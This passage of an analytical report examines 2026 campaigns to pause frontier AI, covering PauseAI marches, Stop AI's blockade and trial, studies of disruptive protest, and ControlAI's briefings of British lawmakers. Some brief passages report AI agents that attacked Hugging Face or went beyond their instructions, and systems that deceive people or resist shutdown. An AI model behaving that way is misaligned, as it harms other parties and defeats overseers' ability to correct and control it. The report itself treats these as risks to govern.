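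Hassabis went further in July. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that he proposed that companies share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch, and that the labs could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks. The marchers' plan would start a slowdown once everyone else agreed to one, without requiring a discovery of danger.

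Anthropic also came close to the marchers' wording. In a 4 June blog post, covered in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, it said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It added that if systems existed to verify a slowdown, it would expect to slow or pause when other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. Sloan took this as the marchers' demand with extra clauses. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Sorta Calls for Pause on AI Development* called the statement halfhearted and suggested that the company may have had its future shareholders in mind.

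Anthropic "expects" to pause, which is weaker than a promise, and the verification systems don't exist yet, though it said it would help build them. The post appeared between the first and second San Francisco marches, but Anthropic presented it as a response to AI systems getting close to building their own successors.

OpenAI was the only company that paused anything, and protesters had nothing to do with it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described it as a pause in parts of frontier development. In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model until then.

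### Practising for a crisis

PauseAI doesn't expect small protests to win much by themselves. Da Rui and Fournes borrow an idea from Mark and Paul Engler, who write about protest movements. The Englers argue that an event occasionally draws a surge of people into a cause, and politicians will briefly consider things they would normally refuse. Only a movement that already has organisers and a clear demand can use that time. So PauseAI trains volunteers who train other volunteers, and has built a rapid-response system, which it has used once, when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos.

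Others think the small protests do harm in the meantime. The writer Anton Leicht argues that a badly run movement could ruin AI safety's two strong assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. He also worries that sensible organisations will be associated with "perceived crackpot protesters". That worry seemed more concrete in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

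A commenter under da Rui and Fournes' essay doubted that politicians need a movement, since a government had just banned Fable, an Anthropic model, with no visible public campaign. Fournes replied that one executive can undo overnight what another did overnight, and that policies last longer when voters want them. This is a decent answer about how long policies last, but in giving it Fournes concedes that a government can act quickly without a public campaign.

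September 2026 resembled the moment PauseAI had been preparing for. Within a week, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman warned about losing control of the future to AI. But Stop the AI Race's rally a few days later drew only about two dozen people, and its next San Francisco march drew fewer than half as many as the one in July, if the count of 400 is right.

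PauseAI could fairly reply that alarming words from insiders aren't a disaster, that a protest outside a software conference on a Thursday morning is a poor test, and that its money was due to run out in October. Some of the energy went to Irreplaceable, which was about two months old when it ran rallies in 50 places. An organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke at the one outside OpenAI. This is roughly what PauseAI predicted, except that a newcomer with much wider aims did the organising.

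Neither side in the debate over whether repeated small marches weaken the message offers a measurement of public opinion before and after a march. Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student at the November rally, accepted that people might hear the movement as a whisper, but said there would be silence if the protesters stopped.

### One demand, many grievances

The London march was an attempt to unite people with different complaints behind one demand. Fournes told the crowd that they disagreed about plenty but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Transformer's reporter found illustrators with a flag calling AI "the thief of everything", people worried about data centres and water, and a musician who wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. That scheme would restrict how people use AI but might not slow its development.

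Afterwards the marchers sat down at tables to talk. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who had come about present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". An attendee disputed this in the comments, saying that each table had listed its own concerns, nobody seemed to change their mind, and the organising groups had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march. I believe the attendee on this point, because PauseAI was trying to raise money with its version. The same attendee complained that one PauseAI speaker hadn't mentioned extinction.

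Leicht objects that a movement that takes up every worry about AI will drop extinction when laws are written, because data centre moratoriums and child safety bills rally crowds more easily. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks it is a worse mistake to campaign only on extinction. McCoy argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the groups that take part will shape the result. McCoy also thinks talk of extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, while jobs, surveillance, children and data centres might. A 2025 poll by Seismic supports part of this argument, since extinction came last among the public's worries about AI.

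The attendance figures give McCoy's argument little support. The July march drew the biggest San Francisco crowd with a single, rather technical demand about what chief executives should promise, while the broad coalition's walkout drew two dozen people outside OpenAI. The comparison is rough because the march was on a Saturday and the walkout on a Tuesday, but it suggests that people can bring their own reasons to a narrow demand, as the July marchers did with rents and job cuts.

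The October walkout strained the arrangement further. The partners on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include the climate group Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United, Women's March, Food & Water Watch, Schools Drop ICE and Stop the AI Race. All of them endorsed a freeze, but people asked for different things on the day. Organisers in Boston wanted development frozen until there were stronger safety measures and public oversight, while the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association demanded "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News (2026). A freeze on frontier models would not remove the software already in classrooms, and a school district could remove it without slowing any AI lab.

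PauseAI tries to keep its message consistent through rules. Its national groups agree to a common message, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. One of its Australian volunteers guesses that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI, and says the group keeps steering politicians and journalists back to extinction. That works for an organisation with a membership and a brand, but a coalition of independent groups has no such control. When Anthropic went public on 19 November, protesters in New York carried flags against tech oligarchs, immigration enforcement and war as well as for a freeze. In San Francisco, Africanews' *US* (2026) noted signs reading "Ban RSI", and a speaker asked for a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems upgrade themselves.

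## Stop AI's blockades and the effects of disruptive protest

PauseAI's code of conduct forbids violence and requires volunteers to obey the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had been involved in the group, wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, a small group based across the bay from San Francisco.

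Stop AI wants a permanent, binding international ban on superintelligence and on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. This demand goes further than the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories would lift their prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied. Members don't always describe the demand the same way. In KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025), the group's interim leader, Matthew Hall, mentions only superintelligence. A ban that included artificial general intelligence would apply much sooner than a ban on superintelligence alone, perhaps to models that companies are training now.

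### Chaining the door

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* gives the prosecution's account. OpenAI called 911, and police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

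Sharp would have classed the blockade as intervention, but it probably delayed very little work, because OpenAI trains its models in data centres and 22 February was a Saturday. It could succeed only through publicity or, afterwards, through the courts.

Stop AI looked forward to going to court, announcing that the trial would be the first in which "a jury of normal people" considered the threat of extinction from AI. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old retired teacher, was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses an illegal act committed to prevent a more serious harm.

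The defence wanted evidence from Sam Altman about the dangers of AI. In November 2025 an investigator served him with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre, during his talk with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The incident made national news, but the court quashed the subpoena a month later. Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, did testify for the defence.

A defendant who argues necessity usually has to show that the danger was immediate and that there was no adequate lawful way to prevent it. That is hard to show for a technology that might become catastrophic at some unknown date, and the officers' offer of the pavement probably weakened the defence further. In June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She told reporters that the verdict surprised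 her, given Russell's testimony, and made her "disappointed in humans".

According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, the judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free-speech concerns. Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and fines that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

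IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* describes Kaufmyn as apparently the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had already spent time in the county jail in December 2025, accused of violating an order to stay away from OpenAI, so Kaufmyn is more likely the first to serve a sentence.

The trial got Stop AI less attention than the subpoena had. About 20 supporters came to the press conference when the trial opened, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there, though CBS News later covered the conviction in *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*. Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed its plans. Kaufmyn has since turned to the city's elected supervisors because, she says, "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". The supervisors cannot ban a technology worldwide, so she is probably looking for allies.

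Other protesters have tried similar tactics. In August 2026, students occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington for two hours before the authorities removed 13 of them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

### Why most groups insist on non-violence

Stop AI nearly collapsed in November 2025. Hall had begun to talk less about extinction because he thought people shut down when they get too scared. Morgan (2026) reports that Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the change, stormed out of a planning meeting and later returned to ask for access to the group's money. According to Hall, Kirchner hit him several times after being denied access and said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

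Kirchner apologised, but the group expelled him, and he disappeared. Members then warned OpenAI and the police that he might be a danger to AI company staff, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and he was still missing in July 2026. The members' decision to report their own co-founder to the police is fairly good evidence that the group was sincere about non-violence.

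People blamed the movement after the attack on Altman's house in April 2026, although both PauseAI and Stop AI said the suspect had never been a member. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI campaigners, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, disagreed with blaming violence on the mere existence of protest groups and warned that ignoring people's concerns feeds resentment.

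Stop AI condemned the attack, as PauseAI had. It said the suspect had once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting when told yes. Valerie Sizemore, one of its five leaders, said the attack made organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". Alarming messages could plausibly provoke violence, and peaceful groups could plausibly prevent some of it, but a single case can't show which effect is larger.

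People who object that AI companies are risking human lives have a straightforward moral reason to be non-violent. At a vigil outside San Francisco's City Hall in late 2025, Stop AI's members prayed for the companies' staff too, and called their lives sacred.

The strategic case for non-violence rests partly on history. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared violent and non-violent resistance campaigns and found the non-violent ones about twice as likely to succeed. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) summarises their explanation that people see violent campaigns as less legitimate and are slower to join them. Most of those campaigns were trying to overthrow a government or expel an occupying power, so the ratio can't be applied to AI protest. The point about recruitment carries over better, since the AI protest groups are small and badly need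 recruits.

Violence is also poorly suited to winning the worldwide ban that campaigners want, which governments would have to agree to. Hurting one executive would leave every rival lab working and give officials a reason to treat the whole movement as a security threat.

PauseAI thinks a peaceful group shouldn't break the law, while Stop AI thinks it has to. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on how disruption affects public support, but all those described below concern other movements.

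### Experiments on disruptive tactics

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants according to Psyciencia, that compared reactions to moderate and extreme protests. It defines extreme protests as those that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. Chaining an office door would probably count as extreme.

Participants gave less support to movements that used extreme tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of the cause itself. This was true of sympathisers too. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer teaches, conservatives lost enthusiasm for anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic, and liberals lost enthusiasm for anti-Trump protesters who blocked cars on the way to a campaign event. Feinberg and colleagues argue that people who think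 a protest is immoral feel less connected to the protesters, so they identify with them less and support them less.

Activists seem not to expect this. In a pilot survey of 121 of them, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they generally thought such tactics would win support.

A disruptive group might still help its more moderate allies. When a movement's extreme groups change how much support its moderate groups get, researchers call this a radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if people blame them for what the extreme groups do.

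*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate, with 2,772 American participants in total. In each, participants read about one campaign group, then about a second, moderate group that was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied whether the first group had a moderate or radical goal and whether it used peaceful or radical tactics.

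In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale, while support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25, about a quarter as much. In the climate experiment, support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100. Both gains are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

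The radical group's goals made almost no difference to support for the moderates. If the same is true for AI, only Stop AI's blockades, not its demand for a permanent ban, could make a pause look modest. But the fictional radicals behaved much worse than Stop AI, dousing delivery trucks with animal blood or throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. Blockades with a padlock may be too mild to produce the same contrast.

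A real campaign offers some support for the positive effect. In November 2022, YouGov surveyed 1,741 British adults just before the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to have warmed to Friends of the Earth.

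However, the UN climate summit COP27 overlapped with the blockade, and the survey had no comparison group that missed the protests. The researchers argue that if the summit explained the result, awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have been linked to support for climate policies, and it wasn't. That is a reasonable reply, but it also means that the moderates' gain brought no measurable increase in support for climate policies.

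Newer studies mostly find that disruptive protest makes activists less popular without reducing support for their cause. Joly and colleagues showed 1,698 people in Germany one of three invented news reports about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. The protesters either gathered in a park, blocked the street, or blocked the street and faced a violent driver. Support for their actions averaged 8.0 on an 11-point scale for the park, 5.9 for the blocked street and 5.6 for the blocked street with the violent driver. Support for their demands and feelings about other climate groups barely changed, so there was no radical flank effect in either direction. The sample was two-thirds male and leaned left, though the pattern held in the subgroups the researchers checked.

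Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues at the University of Queensland, one with 178 Australian students and one with 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a rally with placards or a blockade with spray paint. In both experiments, participants thought worse of the activists who used the blockade. The British participants, who answered more detailed questions, became more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it.

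| Study | Participants | The disruptive group or its action | The cause | Other groups in the movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | 3,399 | Lost support | Lost support in five of six experiments | – |
| Simpson and colleagues | 2,772 | Lost support | No change | Moderate group gained slightly |
| Just Stop Oil panel | 1,415 | – | No link with awareness of the protests | Friends of the Earth gained |
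| Joly and colleagues | 1,698 | Lost support | No change | No change |
| Nylund and colleagues | 178 and 511 | Lost support | Concern rose among the 511 | No sign of a loss |

### Why the results disagree

Every study that measured support for the disruptive group found a loss. Results differ on support for the wider movement, probably in part because some people's opinions were already more settled than others'. Nylund suggests that support for climate action survives bad protests because so many people now accept that the problem is urgent. In the German experiment, 23 per cent of those who read about the gathering in the park said afterwards that the activists had blocked a street, apparently because their picture of climate protesters was too firm for one news report to change. Settled opinions can't explain all of the difference, though, since Feinberg and colleagues found losses on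 animal rights and Trump, which were already familiar subjects.

Small choices in experimental design can affect the results. Simpson and colleagues note that their participants read about the radical and moderate groups one after the other, which makes a contrast easier to see. With more time in between, a bad impression of the radicals might have worsened opinions of the moderates. Joly and colleagues add that a march and an occupation usually differ in legality, numbers and location as well as in disruption, so earlier experiments may have measured the combined effect of these differences. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* warns that the effects of protest on attitudes seem to be temporary.

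Ozden makes a more basic complaint in *Feinberg et al., 2020*. The experimenters make sure that everybody reads about a protest, but in real life hardly anybody hears about the peaceful one. A blockade could win over fewer people per view and still win more overall, because so many more people see it. But if a typical viewer ends up less sympathetic than someone who never heard of the protest, a bigger audience makes things worse. An experiment that compares extreme protests only with moderate ones can't show whether this happens.

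Clara Vandeweerdt at the University of Copenhagen (2025) found that disruptive climate protest raised awareness of the issue but turned people against the activists' specific demands. The gain in awareness was much larger than the backlash. Peaceful protest caused no backlash but got almost no attention.

### Blockades in a young movement

The climate results may not apply well to AI, because climate activists address an audience that has already made up its mind. Much of the American support for an AI pause in 2023 may have been pseudo-opinion, meaning answers people gave pollsters without holding a considered view, and such support is easier to lose. Voters who associate AI safety mainly with chained doors may reject the whole idea.

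The radical flank effect also depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for about half a century when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25. PauseAI and Stop AI are new, have similar names and share some early members, and after the attack on Altman's house Fortune introduced them to its readers together. Simpson and colleagues expect the positive effect to shrink or reverse if opponents can convince the public that two groups are really one. This gives PauseAI a good reason to keep saying that it has no connection with Stop AI.

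A young movement, though, has more to gain from being noticed. About 87 per cent of British adults in the YouGov panel had already heard of Just Stop Oil before the M25 blockade, so another blockade could do little to raise awareness. Willer suggests that a new movement could use extreme tactics to get attention, then turn moderate to keep its support. Stop AI has roughly followed that path, from chained doors to City Hall, but much of its national coverage was about a missing co-founder and a feared attack. Nobody seems to have polled the public before and after one of its blockades, and so few people heard about them that a poll might not have found any change.

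## ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers and other attempts at persuasion

ControlAI, a British non-profit, briefs lawmakers in person and wants governments to ban superintelligence worldwide. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Andrea Miotti, argues that slowing down on the way to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". The ban Miotti wants would still let developers work on AI for science, defence and most other purposes.

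### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started in the autumn of 2024, so its staff wrote to as many parliamentarians as they could to ask for meetings. According to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, two staff members usually attended each meeting and explained why leading AI researchers think superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Parliamentarians were often surprised that engineers don't program AI systems to deceive people or resist shutdown, and that experts don't know how to prevent this behaviour. The staff then asked them to sign a public statement.

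After a lawmaker signs, ControlAI suggests questions to ask ministers, speeches to give in debates and amendments to bills, and helps draft them. García Martínez began mentioning these steps earlier in meetings after one parliamentarian interrupted to ask what a single lawmaker could do.

More than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement by December 2025, although staffers and MPs who saw it early had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The statement asks for much less than a ban. It cites scientists and chief executives who call reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national security, and asks the Labour government to keep the party's promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI.

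García Martínez had briefed more than 70 lawmakers by May 2025 and had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of these, and only their staff attended the other 14. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatures. Of these, 93 came from Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

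ControlAI says that 48.5 per cent of the parliamentarians it briefs go on to sign, not counting those who already supported the campaign or signed without a meeting. At that rate, about 160 meetings would produce roughly 80 signatures, so about 45 people probably signed by another route, such as an introduction from a colleague. ControlAI credits only 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents. The parliamentarians who agreed to a meeting were presumably more interested than those who ignored the first email, and nobody knows how many of those who ignored it would have signed after a meeting.

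García Martínez says the campaign began to spread by itself once it had 40 or 50 supporters, because they introduced their colleagues. The published totals don't really show this. The first 100 signatures took a little over a year, the next 25 took five months, and the total was still "more than 125" at the end of July, when *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on the campaign. ControlAI had begun to ask for a ban by then, so its staff may have stopped seeking signatures on the older statement.

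### Eight other British campaigns

In a 2026 forum post, lgonza and a co-author compare these results with those of eight other British campaigns. They conclude that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history, and they recommend giving ControlAI more money. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The writers disclose these connections but don't say who, if anyone, paid for the work.

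They compared how many people each campaign signed up, how long it took, how many staff worked on Parliament, how much the campaign asked of its supporters, and how familiar the issue was at the start. Two of the eight campaigns are hard to compare with ControlAI at all, because the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. For the other six, the post's totals give these yearly rates:

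| Campaign | Signed up | Period | Staff working on Parliament | Lawmakers a year | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | 94 | About 35 |
| Big Ask (a climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 118 |
| People's Pledge (an EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 87 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 35 |
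| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 17 | Up to 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 9 | 9 |
| Results UK | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | 9 | – |

ControlAI ranks second in lawmakers a year if every kind of lawmaker counts equally. Among MPs, who decide whether a government survives, it was no faster than Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. The 16-month figure is also generous to ControlAI, since García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024. That would make the period 20 months and cut the rate from 94 lawmakers a year to 75.

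The post's reply, that ControlAI started from almost nothing, is a good one. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had already passed a climate act and declared a climate emergency, and 61 per cent of the public wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI. It is less clear that ControlAI deserves the post's "high" rating for how much it asks of supporters, since its statement doesn't commit them to any particular bill.

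None of these numbers measures laws passed. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign ended in a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008, but it had more than 100 allied organisations, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. Zero Hour has the support of nearly twice as many parliamentarians as ControlAI and is still campaigning. Support can also drop sharply at an election. The Conservative Environment Network went from more than 130 MPs to 49 in 2024.

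In Britain, ministers control most of the time for debating laws. Companies concentrate on ministers, while ControlAI has mainly briefed backbenchers and peers. According to lgonza's post, ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone from outside industry had 28 in total. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, so this doesn't prove undue influence, but it suggests that ministers hear industry's arguments most often.

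### From signatures to a bill

Parliamentary activity followed the briefings. ControlAI counts two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. In the 8 January debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, stop anyone from building it in Britain, and seek an international ban. A few weeks later Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, asked when ministers expected superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026), Lord Leong answered for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and that the AI Security Institute was helping to assess the risks.

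On 18 March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group, helped by ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as widespread damage to critical infrastructure. It would also have required a report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar "kill switch" in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. These powers would stop a system that had already gone wrong, so they would slow development only if used.

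Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the kill switch. On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring.

According to its website, ControlAI had also drafted a whole bill and was looking for an MP to introduce it. Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is meant to prevent the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom and to monitor and restrict whatever leads up to it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security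 because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities.

This avoids the problem of choosing a compute threshold, but a regulator might not know what a system can do to the authorities until somebody has built it. So the bill depends on its powers over "precursors", the resources and technologies that could contribute to superintelligence. These powers could slow frontier AI a great deal or barely affect it, depending on how a minister used them.

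More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government called the bill the wrong approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026) but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The bill was due for a second reading on 13 November, but private members' bills seldom become law without government support, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue. On 28 September a Foreign Office minister told the Lords that existing regulators would keep regulating most AI at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

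Google DeepMind would have to obey a British ban, but Google could move the affected research to California, so the bill would also require Britain to push for an international agreement. Berger, one of ControlAI's allies, told Ahmed that success would mean guardrails and official recognition of the threat, but also "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI.

### Who persuaded the prime minister?

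By late November the government's statements on AI sounded much more like ControlAI's. On 19 November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake led the Commons chamber's first debate on regulating advanced AI, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). Eleven days later Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of it. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he promised to chair a cabinet committee on AI and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact.

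The compact would aim to ensure that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts check their work, and that AI serves the public good. It doesn't include a ban or any limit on pace. Donald Trump had already dismissed the idea, writing in a September post that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

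ControlAI can claim some part in this, since it had briefed the prime minister's office by May, though probably before Burnham took over. But Burnham had stronger reasons to act. The AI Security Institute wrote to him on 29 November, warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and he thought attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. On 7 September, the AI minister had told Parliament about AI agents that went beyond their instructions over the summer, including in the institute's own tests (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

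The briefings probably made the most difference to how quickly Parliament reacted. When the summer's incidents frightened people, ControlAI had a finished bill, an MP willing to introduce it and a list of parliamentarians who had already publicly said they were worried. Without the campaign, Burnham might well have given much the same speech, but Sobel's bill would probably not have existed in September.

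### Canada, Germany and the United States

In a LessWrong post signed Andrea (2026), Miotti calls Britain the proof of concept for other countries. One ControlAI employee in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. The Canadian Parliament then held hearings on superintelligence, whose witnesses included Miotti, a ControlAI colleague and two leaders of the Future of Life Institute. The AI Governance Tracker lists Canadian supporters from the Liberals, the Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois, as well as seven senators. The Canadian campaign asks for a prohibition, a stronger demand than the original British statement made.

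ControlAI also has one employee in Germany. In the United States, slightly more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. *Superintelligent AI*, a summary on ControlAI's website, gives a total of more than 400 lawmakers across the four countries, with more than 125 British and 30 Canadian supporters. It gives no number of supporters for Germany or the United States.

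### Changing minds with a talk or an article

No one has run a randomized trial of ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers, so the effect of the briefings themselves is unknown. Two 2026 studies tested similar arguments on the public by asking the same people for their opinions before and after.

On 11 March, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 filled in matching surveys before and after. The surveys asked how likely AI was to kill or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely without interference.

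Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent. That exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven wide ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

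| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern makes sense, since newcomers had the most to learn. It may also explain why lawmakers who had never heard of superintelligence sometimes agreed to sign straight after a meeting. The expert row reflects only two people changing their minds. Half the audience didn't complete both surveys, and people who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in a second form. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree, although the survey was anonymous. Soares, who had a book to promote, also helped write the study.

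The audience was not typical, since 93 per cent already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This rose to 96 per cent afterwards. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent, though they were not asked to assume that nobody would interfere with the companies.

The other study comes from researchers who were not campaigning. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it. They paid Americans to read several pages about AI and answer questions before and after, and analysed the answers of 815 people who passed a reading test. Human-sounding language made little or no difference. To check that reading could change opinions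 at all, they gave a separate group, 97 people after exclusions, a "Doomsday" packet of three published articles about catastrophic risks.

These readers came to see AI's effect on society less positively and lost confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how likely the results would be if opinions had changed with how likely they would be if opinions had not. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Both are strong evidence that opinions changed, but they don't measure by how much. The safety-testing result is also less reliable than it looks, because the questions on that topic were different before and after the reading, and everybody got them in the same order.

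With only 97 participants, the evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed people's views about humans losing control of AI, which is the main point of a ControlAI briefing. The evidence favoured little or no change in how much responsibility readers assigned to developers for harm, so an alarming article may not make people want to regulate the companies.

Neither study followed up with participants after the day itself to see whether their opinions had held, or whether anyone had written to a politician or joined a group. Those are serious gaps for a campaign, which needs support to last until a vote. A parliamentarian's signature is better evidence of lasting support, because it stays on a public list and withdrawing it would be embarrassing.

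### What the public already thinks

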